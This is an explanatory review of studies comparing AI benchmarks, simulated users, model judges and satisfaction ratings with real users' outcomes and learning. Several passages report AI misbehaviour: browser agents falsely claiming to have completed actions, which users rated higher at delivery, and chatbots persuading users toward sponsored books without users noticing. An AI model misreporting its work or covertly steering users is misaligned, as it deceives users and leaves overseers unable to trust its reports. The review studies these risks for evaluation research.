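Studies with people are slow and expensive, so developers mostly evaluate models with benchmarks, simulated users and model judges instead. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, exam questions and simulated patients predicted people's results poorly, but the study's ten scenarios are too few to tell how general the problem is. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison on 396 questions. The models' scores when answering alone correctly identified which model helped people more, but they overstated its lead and gave little indication of which questions people would get wrong. A simulated user predicted people's results better after training on real conversations, though still only moderately well.

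### A benchmark turned into a user study

Chang and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers have widely used to compare models. The questions covered physics, moral judgement and three levels of maths. For the main, preregistered study, 650 people from Prolific received $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. Each person answered 12 questions on one subject, three alone and nine with a chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and participants didn't know which.

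People in one condition went straight to the chatbot, while those in the other first answered each of the nine questions alone. After using the chatbot, the second group corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Some of the corrections may have come just from reconsidering the question.

To get the model-alone scores, the researchers gave each model every question 50 times, in two ways. In the usual benchmark method, the model could reply only with a letter. In the other, it replied freely, as it would in a chat, and GPT-4o then picked out its answer. On high school maths, GPT-4o scored 49% with letter-only replies and 85% with free replies. Averaged over both models and all five subjects, the letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points and the free-reply scores by 10, so about half of the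 mismatch between the benchmark and its users came from the exam format.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with free replies for the models and direct access to the chatbot for their users.

| Subject | People alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone | People alone | People with Llama | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 92 | 99 | 81 | 86 | 88 |
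| High school maths | 41 | 70 | 85 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| College maths | 28 | 52 | 73 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Physics | 55 | 84 | 97 | 46 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral judgement | 73 | 79 | 72 | 79 | 72 | 49 |

The two "people alone" columns should be about the same, because nobody in them had help with those questions. They differ by up to 12 points, which gives an idea of how much a single subject's results can vary by chance.

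GPT-4o did significantly better alone than with a user in every subject except moral judgement. For Llama, the difference was significant only in moral judgement, where users working with the model did better than the model alone. Those users got 72% right, while people working without a model got 79%, so Llama may have made them less accurate, but the difference could be chance.

Averaged across subject areas, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. GPT-4o's users beat Llama's by only 9 points when they went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when they first answered on their own. Chang and colleagues note that a developer might reasonably choose a small, cheap model if its users do almost as well. The benchmark still picked the better model, though, and GPT-4o's advantage looks larger when measured by how much each model helped people. With direct access, GPT-4o raised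 people's accuracy by about 20 points over working alone, and Llama raised it by about 8.

The benchmark was much worse at predicting results on individual questions. Models' free-reply accuracy on a question correlated with their users' accuracy at about 0.45. If the two accuracies had been the same on every question, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, even with so few people answering each one.

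Only 34% of conversations went as the benchmark assumes, with the user asking roughly the original question, the model answering it and the user submitting that answer. The researchers examined more than 300 conversations in which the user answered wrongly even though GPT-4o alone had answered the same question correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the user the correct answer in only 36% of them. Often the user had asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a fact needed to solve the problem. In the medical study, by contrast, more of the failures came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. This is probably because users can match a correct maths answer to one of the four options, but still have to choose from a list of possible illnesses.

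ChatBench may exaggerate the loss because Chang and colleagues prevented participants from copying and pasting the questions. They wanted to imitate someone with a question in their head and to avoid conversations in which people just pasted it in. That is realistic for a health worry but less so for homework, where many people would paste the whole problem or send a photo of it.

### Training a simulated user on real conversations

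Chang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to simulate the participants. The simulated user received a question and wrote a first message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either chose an answer or wrote another message. The researchers fine-tuned it on people's conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. For each test question they ran ten simulated conversations and compared the share of correct answers with the share among real users. These are the correlations across test questions:

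| Prediction based on | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free replies | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning raised the correlation by 22 points for one model and 26 for the other, and the improvement held on questions the simulated user had not been trained on. The 95% intervals for the final correlations are roughly 0.51 to 0.72 and 0.54 to 0.74. The average error in predicted accuracy also fell, from 19 to 15 points for the first model and from 23 to 17 for the second.

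Without fine-tuning, the simulated user predicted people's results less well than giving the model the question directly and letting it reply freely. Its main problem was that it rarely made human mistakes, so it answered far too many questions correctly every time. Even after fine-tuning, it predicted the results of Llama's users only slightly better than the free-reply score did (0.65 against 0.61).

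The test questions were new, but they came from the same five subjects and involved the same two chatbots as in training. The experiment therefore can't show whether the simulated user would work for a third chatbot, which a developer with a new model would want to know.

### Simulated users in longer tasks

The most favourable results come from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). In 909 conversations with nine models, 107 people got tutoring on a maths problem or help writing a document, and rated the model's help from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a model judge rated the simulated conversations. When GPT-4o had only a basic description of the task, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Giving it a detailed profile of each user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation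 cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

These correlations come from 27 averages per task, one for each combination of model and difficulty level or document type. The correlation of 0.77 therefore has a wide 95% interval, roughly 0.5 to 0.9. In the writing task, people rated all the models about equally except for two weak ones, so much of the correlation there may come from the gap between those two and the rest.

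The profiles are a bigger concern, because Dou and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract them from the same conversations whose ratings they were trying to predict. A tutoring profile could include how often the student asked for clarification and what kind of feedback they gave, and both probably depend on how well the tutor was doing. The simulated users therefore had some information about the ratings. Dou and colleagues then used them to rank 18 models, including GPT-5, which none of their participants had tried. A better test would be to build the profiles from earlier conversations and then predict how the same people get on with a new model.

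Simulated customers stood in for people less well in two studies based on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. A program checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the right state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

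Most simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave all the details at once and stayed polite when things went wrong, while a real customer might open with a vague request and complain that a fee was ridiculous. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some features of its messages became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people got worse.

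Customers and the database check also often disagreed. Customers judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The disagreement doesn't show which was right, because earlier audits had found faulty tasks and checks in τ-bench, but a customer can also be satisfied without noticing that the agent booked the wrong thing.

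Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied 18 of the shopping tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose tasks on which the agent, GPT-4o, had averaged a 50% success rate with a simulated user. Its success rate with American participants was quite close, at 45.2%. The simulation was less accurate at individual levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

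Part of the first discrepancy is an artefact of how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so failing all five runs doesn't mean its true rate is zero. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, although it involves only three tasks.

The average also concealed differences between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the requests from speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those from speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated 50% was therefore roughly right for the first group but more than 10 percentage points too high for the second. The result also depended on which model simulated the customer. In a separate test on all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet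 4.5. Someone comparing scores from two papers could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Judges that agree with one another

*User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on requests where a helpful answer might reveal private information. In the study, 94 people evaluated replies in 90 scenarios for helpfulness and privacy protection, and five model judges did the same. The judges agreed closely with one another, but each judge's evaluations correlated poorly with the users'. The users also disagreed with one another about identical replies.

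The agreement among the judges might look like a sign that they were right. But judges can agree because they share the same error, and models that learned from similar text and similar preference data probably share many. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the reply's true quality, an error that all judges share and an error of its own, with variances *Q*, *S* and *E*. If these three parts are unrelated,

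$$\text{corr}(\text{two judges}) = \frac{Q+S}{Q+S+E} \qquad \text{corr}(\text{judge, quality}) = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{Q+S+E}}$$

Suppose the variance in a model judge's scores comes from true quality (*Q* = 1), error shared by all the judges (*S* = 8) and error specific to each judge (*E* = 1). Two judges then correlate with each other at 0.9, but each correlates with true quality at only 0.32. Averaging over more judges of the same kind reduces *E* but not *S*, so the panel's scores become more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

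Disagreement among users also limits how well any single score can predict their ratings. If two users' ratings of the same replies correlate at *ρ*, and that correlation comes entirely from one shared view, even a perfect measure of that view correlates with an individual's ratings at only √*ρ*. For *ρ* = 0.2, the limit is 0.45. Some of the judges' poor correlation with users was therefore unavoidable. A fairer standard is whether a judge predicts a user's rating as well as another user's rating does, or as well as the average of the other users' ratings does.

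The average rating may also be the wrong target. Suppose a model drafts an email to a colleague and explains a missed deadline by mentioning the user's hospital appointment. One user finds this considerate and rates the draft 5, while another finds it a breach of trust and rates it 1. A model trained towards the average of 3 will treat the draft as mediocre for everyone, although neither user thinks it is. In cases like this, the model needs to ask the user or follow a setting they have chosen. An evaluation should report the spread of ratings as well as the mean.

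*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared 13 models' judgements of how private various texts were with those of 677 people, and found model judges promising. But it also found that capturing a general notion of privacy can be very different from representing individual opinions. The two studies are compatible if judges come closer to the average view than to any one person's. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tested how well models simulate users' privacy behaviour, found that even people's own stated attitudes were not always the best predictor of their behaviour.

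### Agents whose users check the result

When an agent reports that it has sent an email or booked a room, the user may not know whether it did. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this situation with nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working as agents in a web browser. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, played 44 users, such as retirees and managers with a deadline, who put 74 tasks into their own words. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements when they received the original instructions and 44% when they received the simulated users' requests.

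For tasks that changed something on a website, the simulated user rated the agent twice, once on delivery and once after seeing what had changed. Average satisfaction with failed actions fell from 3.55 out of 5 on delivery to 2.39 after the check. The share of failed actions that the simulated users believed had been completed fell from 56% to 27%. In the shopping study, people's ratings fell similarly once they learned what they had bought.

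Some of this drop came from the way Li and colleagues defined failure. Many simulated users had asked to review a draft, and the agent had correctly stopped without sending it. The automatic check counted this as a failure because the original task was to send it. The simulated user still had the original instruction at the second rating, so it marked the agent down for following its own request. In 138 such cases, satisfaction fell from 3.69 to 1.86. In the 205 other failures that Li and colleagues analysed, it fell from 3.25 to 2.42. Among these, satisfaction at delivery was higher when the agent misreported the result (3.47) than when it reported the result accurately (3.13). A developer who trained agents on ratings at delivery could therefore end up rewarding false reports.

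Two human annotators rated 990 of the results. Each gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user in about 37% of cases on delivery, and in 32% and 36% of cases after the check. On delivery, their ratings were within one point of the simulated user's almost 80% of the time, but two people choosing ratings at random would be that close 52% of the time. The annotators agreed with GPT-5.6-terra much more often about whether an agent had met a particular requirement (86% and 88%), so the model seems more useful for checking requirements than for predicting satisfaction.

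The annotators were not users either. They read conversations between agents and simulated users, so the comparison can't show how satisfied someone would be with an agent that had mishandled their own booking. GPT-5.6-terra both played the users and judged whether the agents had met the requirements, so its quirks could affect both measures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated satisfaction cannot replace feedback from real users.

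### The same model in the product people use

Researchers usually send benchmark questions to a model through its API, the interface that programs use. But most people use a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the chatbot interface. Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API, and the answers were more consistent when the researchers repeated a question.

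The differences on individual tests were sometimes much larger. One benchmark measures sycophancy by describing a moral dispute from both sides and checking whether the model agrees with the storyteller each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than on the website, so an API test would have made the product look much less sycophantic than it was. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by 5 points through the API but fell slightly behind it on the website.

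The two routes' rankings of the seven systems had an average correlation of 0.52 across benchmarks, which probably overstates the problem. On MMLU, where the correlation was only 0.11, all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, so small random differences could reorder them even if the researchers had used the same route twice. On a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96.

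Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to their API requests. The typical gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They also couldn't confirm that the websites and the API used exactly the same model. User studies can also have this weakness. ChatBench's participants used a chat window that the researchers had built, and their results might have been different in the ChatGPT app.

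### The test a substitute must pass

A developer needs a substitute that ranks systems in the same order as real users' outcomes do, on tasks that weren't used to build or tune it. The substitute doesn't have to resemble people in every way. If all simulated customers were equally polite, for example, they might raise every agent's score by the same amount, and the best one would still score highest.

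To test whether a substitute can stand in for participants, researchers would need to measure goal completion for several systems, once with people and once with the substitute. A substitute that ranks systems at random will get the whole order right half the time with two systems, one time in six with three, and one time in 24 with four. A perfect match would therefore be significant at the usual 5% level only with at least four systems. The systems also have to differ enough for the results with people to establish an order. Small differences take very large studies to detect, so it makes sense to begin with systems that have larger differences.

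None of these validation studies meets the full standard. ChatBench used new questions and measured outcomes, but tested only two chatbots. SimulatorArena tested nine models, but mainly compared ratings, and its best simulated users drew on the conversations they were supposed to predict. In both customer-service studies, people used only one agent. PRISM-X's simulated users came close to people's overall ranking of four models, but that ranking was based on preference.

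To reduce costs, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Developers would have to repeat the check after training a model against the simulated user, because training can exploit differences between the simulated user and a real person. This may be why the writing assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-playing model did so much better in simulation than with real people.

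## What changes users' ratings besides the result

People's ratings of a model they have just used depend on more than whether they got what they wanted. Researchers study what else matters by changing one thing at a time, such as a chatbot's tone or how a web page describes the chatbot, and comparing the ratings. In these experiments, higher ratings only sometimes went with better results.

### The description on the landing page

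Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, showed 162 people in the United States a web page about the model they were about to use. The page gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The description was true for a third of the participants. Another third, the "oversold" group, used a weaker model than the page described, for example GPT-3.5 presented as GPT-5. The "undersold" group used a stronger one. The study used six models, three GPT and three Claude.

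Everyone did three tasks with their model: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. They rated the model before and after the tasks. Beforehand, the oversold group rated its usefulness and ease of use 4.21 out of 5 and the undersold group rated them 3.96, a difference of 0.25 (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.48). On a scale from 1 to 7, the groups rated its intelligence 5.46 and 4.79, a difference of 0.67 (0.28 to 1.06).

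Morabito and colleagues report that the two groups' ratings had moved closer together after the tasks, but that a gap remained. They don't test its size in the main text, so it is unclear how much of the effect survived. Any remaining gap is notable because the undersold group had better models, and should have finished with the higher ratings if people had rated only what they experienced. Two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family and none used the strongest, while the reverse was true of the undersold group.

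In the last task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but the same imbalance makes that uncertain, because people with a weaker model may have had to try more often.

GPT-5 scored the finished work. Moving up one level in the model's true strength raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (*p* = 0.0006). Moving up one level in the description, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, with an interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.39. The description may have had no effect on people's work, but a moderate effect is also possible.

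Morabito and colleagues conclude that users rate "the pitch, not the product". Part of their evidence is that the quality of users' work did not predict how their impressions of the model's usefulness and intelligence changed. The correlations were −0.01 for usefulness (interval −0.17 to 0.15) and 0.11 for intelligence (−0.05 to 0.26). Whether the model had met users' expectations did predict these changes, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50.

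This evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison. Asking whether a model met someone's expectations is close to asking whether their opinion of it went up or down. The quality scores were also noisy. When human raters checked a sample, their scores correlated with one another at only 0.30, and GPT-5 did no better. At that noise level, a true correlation of 0.3 between quality and impressions would appear as about 0.16, and a study of 162 people would fail to detect it almost half the time. Averaging scores across the three tasks helps somewhat.

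Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards. But Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so reputation can affect a vote only if people recognise a model from its writing. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys inside a product, where the name is on the screen.

### A friendly guide and a curt one

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 people to imagine that they had arrived in a foreign capital without their phone or documents and had to find their embassy on a map. A chatbot called NAVI, which ran on GPT-4.1, gave directions to 312 of them. NAVI was warm and encouraging with about half of this group and brief and curt with the rest, but the route was the same. The other 158 people clicked through written instructions instead.

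| Outcome | Friendly | Direct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19 to 133) | 101.9 | 95.9 | 6.0 (95% interval 2.3 to 9.7) |
| Found the embassy | 76% | 62% | 14 points (4 to 24) |
| Agreed that NAVI effectively helped (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 5.98 | Not significant (*p* = 0.32) |

A developer who chose between the two chatbots by satisfaction would have picked the one whose users did better. But the satisfaction score adds up ratings of 19 statements, including "I felt that we could laugh easily together", so a friendly chatbot was bound to score higher on some of them. The 6-point difference averages about a third of a point per statement. The question about whether NAVI had helped with the task is closer to what a developer would want to know, and users' answers to it did not clearly differ between the two chatbots.

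Participants never learned whether they had picked the right building, so someone who confidently chose the wrong one had no reason to rate NAVI lower. Among chatbot users, those who picked the right building were only 2.3 points more satisfied after adjustment for tone and other factors, with an interval from −1.6 to 6.2.

Tone may not explain the better results either. Both chatbots held back some details until the user asked, such as the fact that the right church was the tallest one. Derner and colleagues told the direct version not to suggest follow-up questions, and the friendly one to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused. The two versions therefore differed in the help they gave as well as in tone, although the two groups of users sent about the same number of messages.

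People with the written instructions succeeded most often. They received every detail without having to ask, so part of their advantage came from getting more information. When directions fit on a page, making people get them through a chatbot means they can miss details. Derner and colleagues asked the group with written instructions a different satisfaction question, so we don't know whether people liked the instructions more or less than the chatbots.

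Ratings also varied with how often people used chatbots. For each step up a seven-point scale of use, satisfaction was 2.6 points higher (1.4 to 3.7), but the odds of finding the embassy were about 15% lower. If one product's users were two steps higher on this scale than another's, its satisfaction score could be about 5 points higher for that reason alone, nearly as much as friendliness added to NAVI's score.

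### Recommendations that serve a sponsor

In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, people rated chatbots above a search page, even when the chatbots promoted sponsored books. We can see how the promotion itself affected ratings by comparing two chatbots from the first of the two experiments. One placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally (403 people), while the other had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones (404 people).

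| Outcome | Neutral | Promoting | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 26.8% | 61.2% | 34.4 points (27.9 to 40.8) |
| Overall experience (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.16 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.13) |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.16 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Confidence that the book was a good fit (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.79 | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.08) |

Steering changed the choices of about a third of the users but barely changed their ratings. The intervals rule out a drop of more than about 0.14 points in satisfaction and 0.17 in confidence. Only 22% of users of the promoting chatbot reported noticing any bias. The models rarely invented facts, but they wrote much more about the sponsored books and often added warnings or lukewarm remarks about the others. Someone who sees only the conversation has little to compare these descriptions with.

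These ratings were not necessarily wrong, since the sponsored books were picked at random and were probably about as suitable as the rest. The experiment shows that the ratings did not reveal whose interests the chatbot was serving. Researchers would have to promote books that suit the reader badly to find out whether ratings would also fail to reflect real harm.

A second experiment, run a few weeks later, included a chatbot that promoted books just as hard but came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label. Of its users, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. Its users rated their overall experience 0.13 points lower than users of the unlabelled promoting chatbot did (interval 0.00 to 0.26). This difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, a company that optimised for ratings would have a reason to remove the warning.

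### How much accuracy counts in a vote

Advertising and tone are easy to vary in an experiment, but accuracy, length and layout vary together in ordinary answers, so separating their effects takes a statistical model. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted one to about 128,000 Chatbot Arena votes on English-language prompts from 2024 and 2025. The voters chose between two answers rather than rating their satisfaction, but they had asked the questions themselves.

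The model gives each answer a value for the user,

$$V = V_{\text{style}} + V_{\text{model}} - w\,L(s)$$

The first term covers length, lists, tables, emoji and similar features. The second covers whatever else people like about the model that wrote the answer. In the third, *s* is an accuracy score from 0 to 10, *L(s)* is the value lost compared with a perfect 10, and *w* is how much this user cares about accuracy, with an average of 1. The difference between two answers' values then gives the chance that the user prefers one to the other, by the same Bradley–Terry formula as in reward modelling. (Users can also reject both answers, and the model treats this as a third option.)

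If everything else is equal, a user of average tastes prefers a perfect answer, scored 10, to one scored 7 only 57% of the time (statistical interval about 56% to 58%), a difference of 0.29 in log-odds. Bigger errors matter more, and the same user prefers an answer scored 7 to one scored 3 in 73% of cases. Lengthening an answer by one standard deviation, which roughly triples it, adds 0.39 to the log-odds, so the user picks the longer answer 60% of the time. The user would therefore prefer a long answer scored 7 to a perfect answer a third of its length slightly more than half the time.

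A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of these answers, and no person checked it. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore both answers to 1,400 prompts. The two models put an answer in the same band (low, middle or high) 81% of the time, but Claude gave a middle score to only 46% of the answers that GLM had put in the middle band. This disagreement matters because, if many answers scored 7 were really as accurate as those scored 10, voters care more about accuracy than the 57% estimate implies. For some prompts, such as a request for a poem, accuracy means little, and the judge scored consistency and whether the answer followed instructions.

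Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give judged accuracy no weight. This is not a count of people who are happy to be misinformed. The figure depends on the assumption that the weights follow a bell curve, with any negative ones set to zero. A version of the model that allowed negative weights fitted the data just as well, and in that version 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate answers. The model also treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so it can't distinguish someone who never cares about accuracy from someone who didn't care about it in one conversation. And a voter who would care a great deal about an error may not have spotted it.

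Tastes in format differ widely. A user of average tastes slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of users prefer one without, and 46% dislike emoji. Fradkin and colleagues used their model to predict that if Gemini 2.5 Pro received up to four instructions about a user's tastes, its tailored answer would beat its ordinary one 68% of the time. Nearly all of the predicted gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and little came from changes in accuracy, much as surface features predicted votes on plans in Planorama. Links alone made up 42% of the gain, although the model treats working and broken links alike. No one voted on the tailored answers, but the prediction suggests that a company could win many more votes without making its answers more accurate.

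Asking users what matters to them may not reveal such influences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. They tended to pick the one that would take more effort to write, and urgency had no detectable effect. But when they ranked four possible reasons, urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06. Effort came a close second at 2.18, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion. A developer who relied on the ranking would still have given urgency far too much weight.

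### Users who finish the task give higher ratings

Ratings do give some information about results, and the largest body of evidence for this comes from a product in everyday use. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 conversations with TWIZ-v2, an assistant on Amazon's Alexa devices that guides people through recipes and household repairs. TWIZ-v2 invited users to rate each conversation from 1 to 5 at the end, and they rated just over 5,000.

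Users who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, and those who never started one gave 3.05. Completion correlated with ratings at 0.24 (interval about 0.21 to 0.27), somewhat higher than the average of 0.164 that Hornbæk and Law found between effectiveness and satisfaction. Ratings follow results more closely here than in the embassy task, probably because a cook can see whether dinner is getting made. However, completion only means that the user reached the last step of the instructions, and the data don't show how the dish turned out.

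This correlation doesn't show that an assistant with higher ratings helps more people finish, because it compares different users of one assistant. People who finish a recipe probably wanted to cook from the start, and they had found a recipe they liked. Many who never started may have been trying out a new feature. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that motivation may explain part of the correlation. Five out of six conversations also have no rating, and the ratings that exist cluster at 1 and 5, so people with mild opinions may not have left a rating.

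Suppose we ignore these problems and assume that completing a task really does raise a rating by *g* points. If *p* is the share of users who complete a task, the average ratings of assistants A and B differ by

$$\bar{R}_B - \bar{R}_A = g\,(p_B - p_A) + m$$

where *m* is the effect of everything else, such as tone, reputation and layout. Take *g* as 1.12, the difference between 4.17 and 3.05. If 20 percentage points fewer people finish with B, its average rating falls by 0.22. That is less than the 0.31 points by which Salvi's readers rated their experience with the neutral chatbot above the search page. If B had an advantage of that size in manner or format, it would come out 0.09 points ahead of A while helping far fewer people. Within each assistant, those who finished would still give ratings more than a point higher than those who didn't.

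The formula also shows that ratings rank assistants correctly when the difference in results is large, users can see the results, and the assistants are otherwise similar. This may be why the best model overall got the highest ratings in the crossword experiment by Lee and colleagues.

Having outsiders rate the transcripts doesn't solve the problem. Ferreira and colleagues had three annotators score 100 of the conversations from the user's point of view. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.70 with one another but at only 0.24 with the users' own ratings, and averaged 2.7 against the users' 3.4. The users knew things that weren't in the transcripts, such as whether they had ever meant to cook.

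### When satisfaction is the right outcome

A satisfaction rating records how someone felt about the help, which depends on what they had expected and what they knew about the result when they answered. Sometimes that feeling is what a developer needs to know about, for example when someone writes a story for their own pleasure. The same is true of preferences about format, because a person who finds tables easier to read is better off with a table even if the facts are the same.

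For other goals, a hindsight rating is usually more informative. But some results never become clear to the user, such as an illness that a chatbot failed to mention, and then we learn little even from a hindsight rating. Flattering advice is a particular risk because people may like it for the flattery that makes it bad.

Satisfaction is a useful measure alongside goal completion. If two assistants help users win the same number of claims, the one that people find less tiring is better. A low rating for an assistant that gets good results is also worth investigating, because people may stop using an assistant they find unpleasant and lose its benefits.

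## Learning: results with help and results after it is withdrawn

A student who asks a chatbot to solve an equation may want to learn to solve the next one alone, in an exam. A correct answer does not give them that ability. To find out whether the chatbot helped such a student, a study has to test what they can do without it after the conversation ends.

Researchers distinguish assisted performance (how well people do a task with the model) from unassisted performance (how well they do a similar task afterwards without it). They can then estimate separately how having the model during practice changes people's practice scores and how it changes their scores on a later test that everyone takes without it.

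Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that companies' current usage records capture performance much more easily than learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same code with AI even when only one of them has learned anything.

### Better practice scores, worse exam scores

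The best-known evidence that the two effects can have opposite signs comes from a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment run there in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

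The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which was GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. A third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had the correct solution to each problem and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control | What students believed |
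|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much as the others |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | They had done better on the exam |

These percentages are relative to the control group's scores. A rise of 127% means the control group averaged less than 44 out of 100 on the practice problems, so these students found them hard, and GPT Base's 48% rise was at most 21 points. The exam loss was 0.19 standard deviations, which is real but modest.

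*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most students with GPT Base simply asked it for the answer, and that it was right only 51% of the time. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT Base's method was wrong on 42% of problems and its arithmetic on 8%. Students may have learned less because they copied instead of practising, or because they copied wrong methods. GPT Tutor fixed both problems, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A current model would seldom get school maths wrong, but a student who can copy a correct answer has even less reason to work it out.

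The last column matters most for alignment because a developer who had asked students how much they learned would have missed the harm from GPT Base and credited GPT Tutor with a gain that did not appear in the exam.

AI may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with or without AI and then worked alone. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the later problems and skipped more. The first experiment may have exaggerated these differences, because its exclusion rule removed people who couldn't do fractions, except those for whom the AI had given the answers. A second experiment addressed that flaw. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a review of this research, reports lower persistence and performance across three such experiments.

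### Gains that students did not notice

An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI, mostly ChatGPT, scored 6.7 percentage points higher than those who weren't on a test taken without it (0.27 standard deviations, *p* = 0.034). A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

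Yet when students rated their own knowledge from 0 to 10, the two groups differed by only 0.02. Their ratings did not reflect the gain, just as students' ratings in Turkey had not reflected a loss. But when Contractor and Reyes asked students who had been allowed AI a more specific question, how much it had changed their test scores, the average answer was close to the measured effect.

This result may differ from the Turkish one because of how students used the chatbot. The undergraduates mostly asked it to explain concepts, and those who used it this way kept their test gains a week later. Students who had it do the writing produced somewhat better essays at first, but that advantage disappeared once they wrote alone. But students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other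 experiments, and the average estimate was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The loss with GPT Base is one of those estimates and is not typical.

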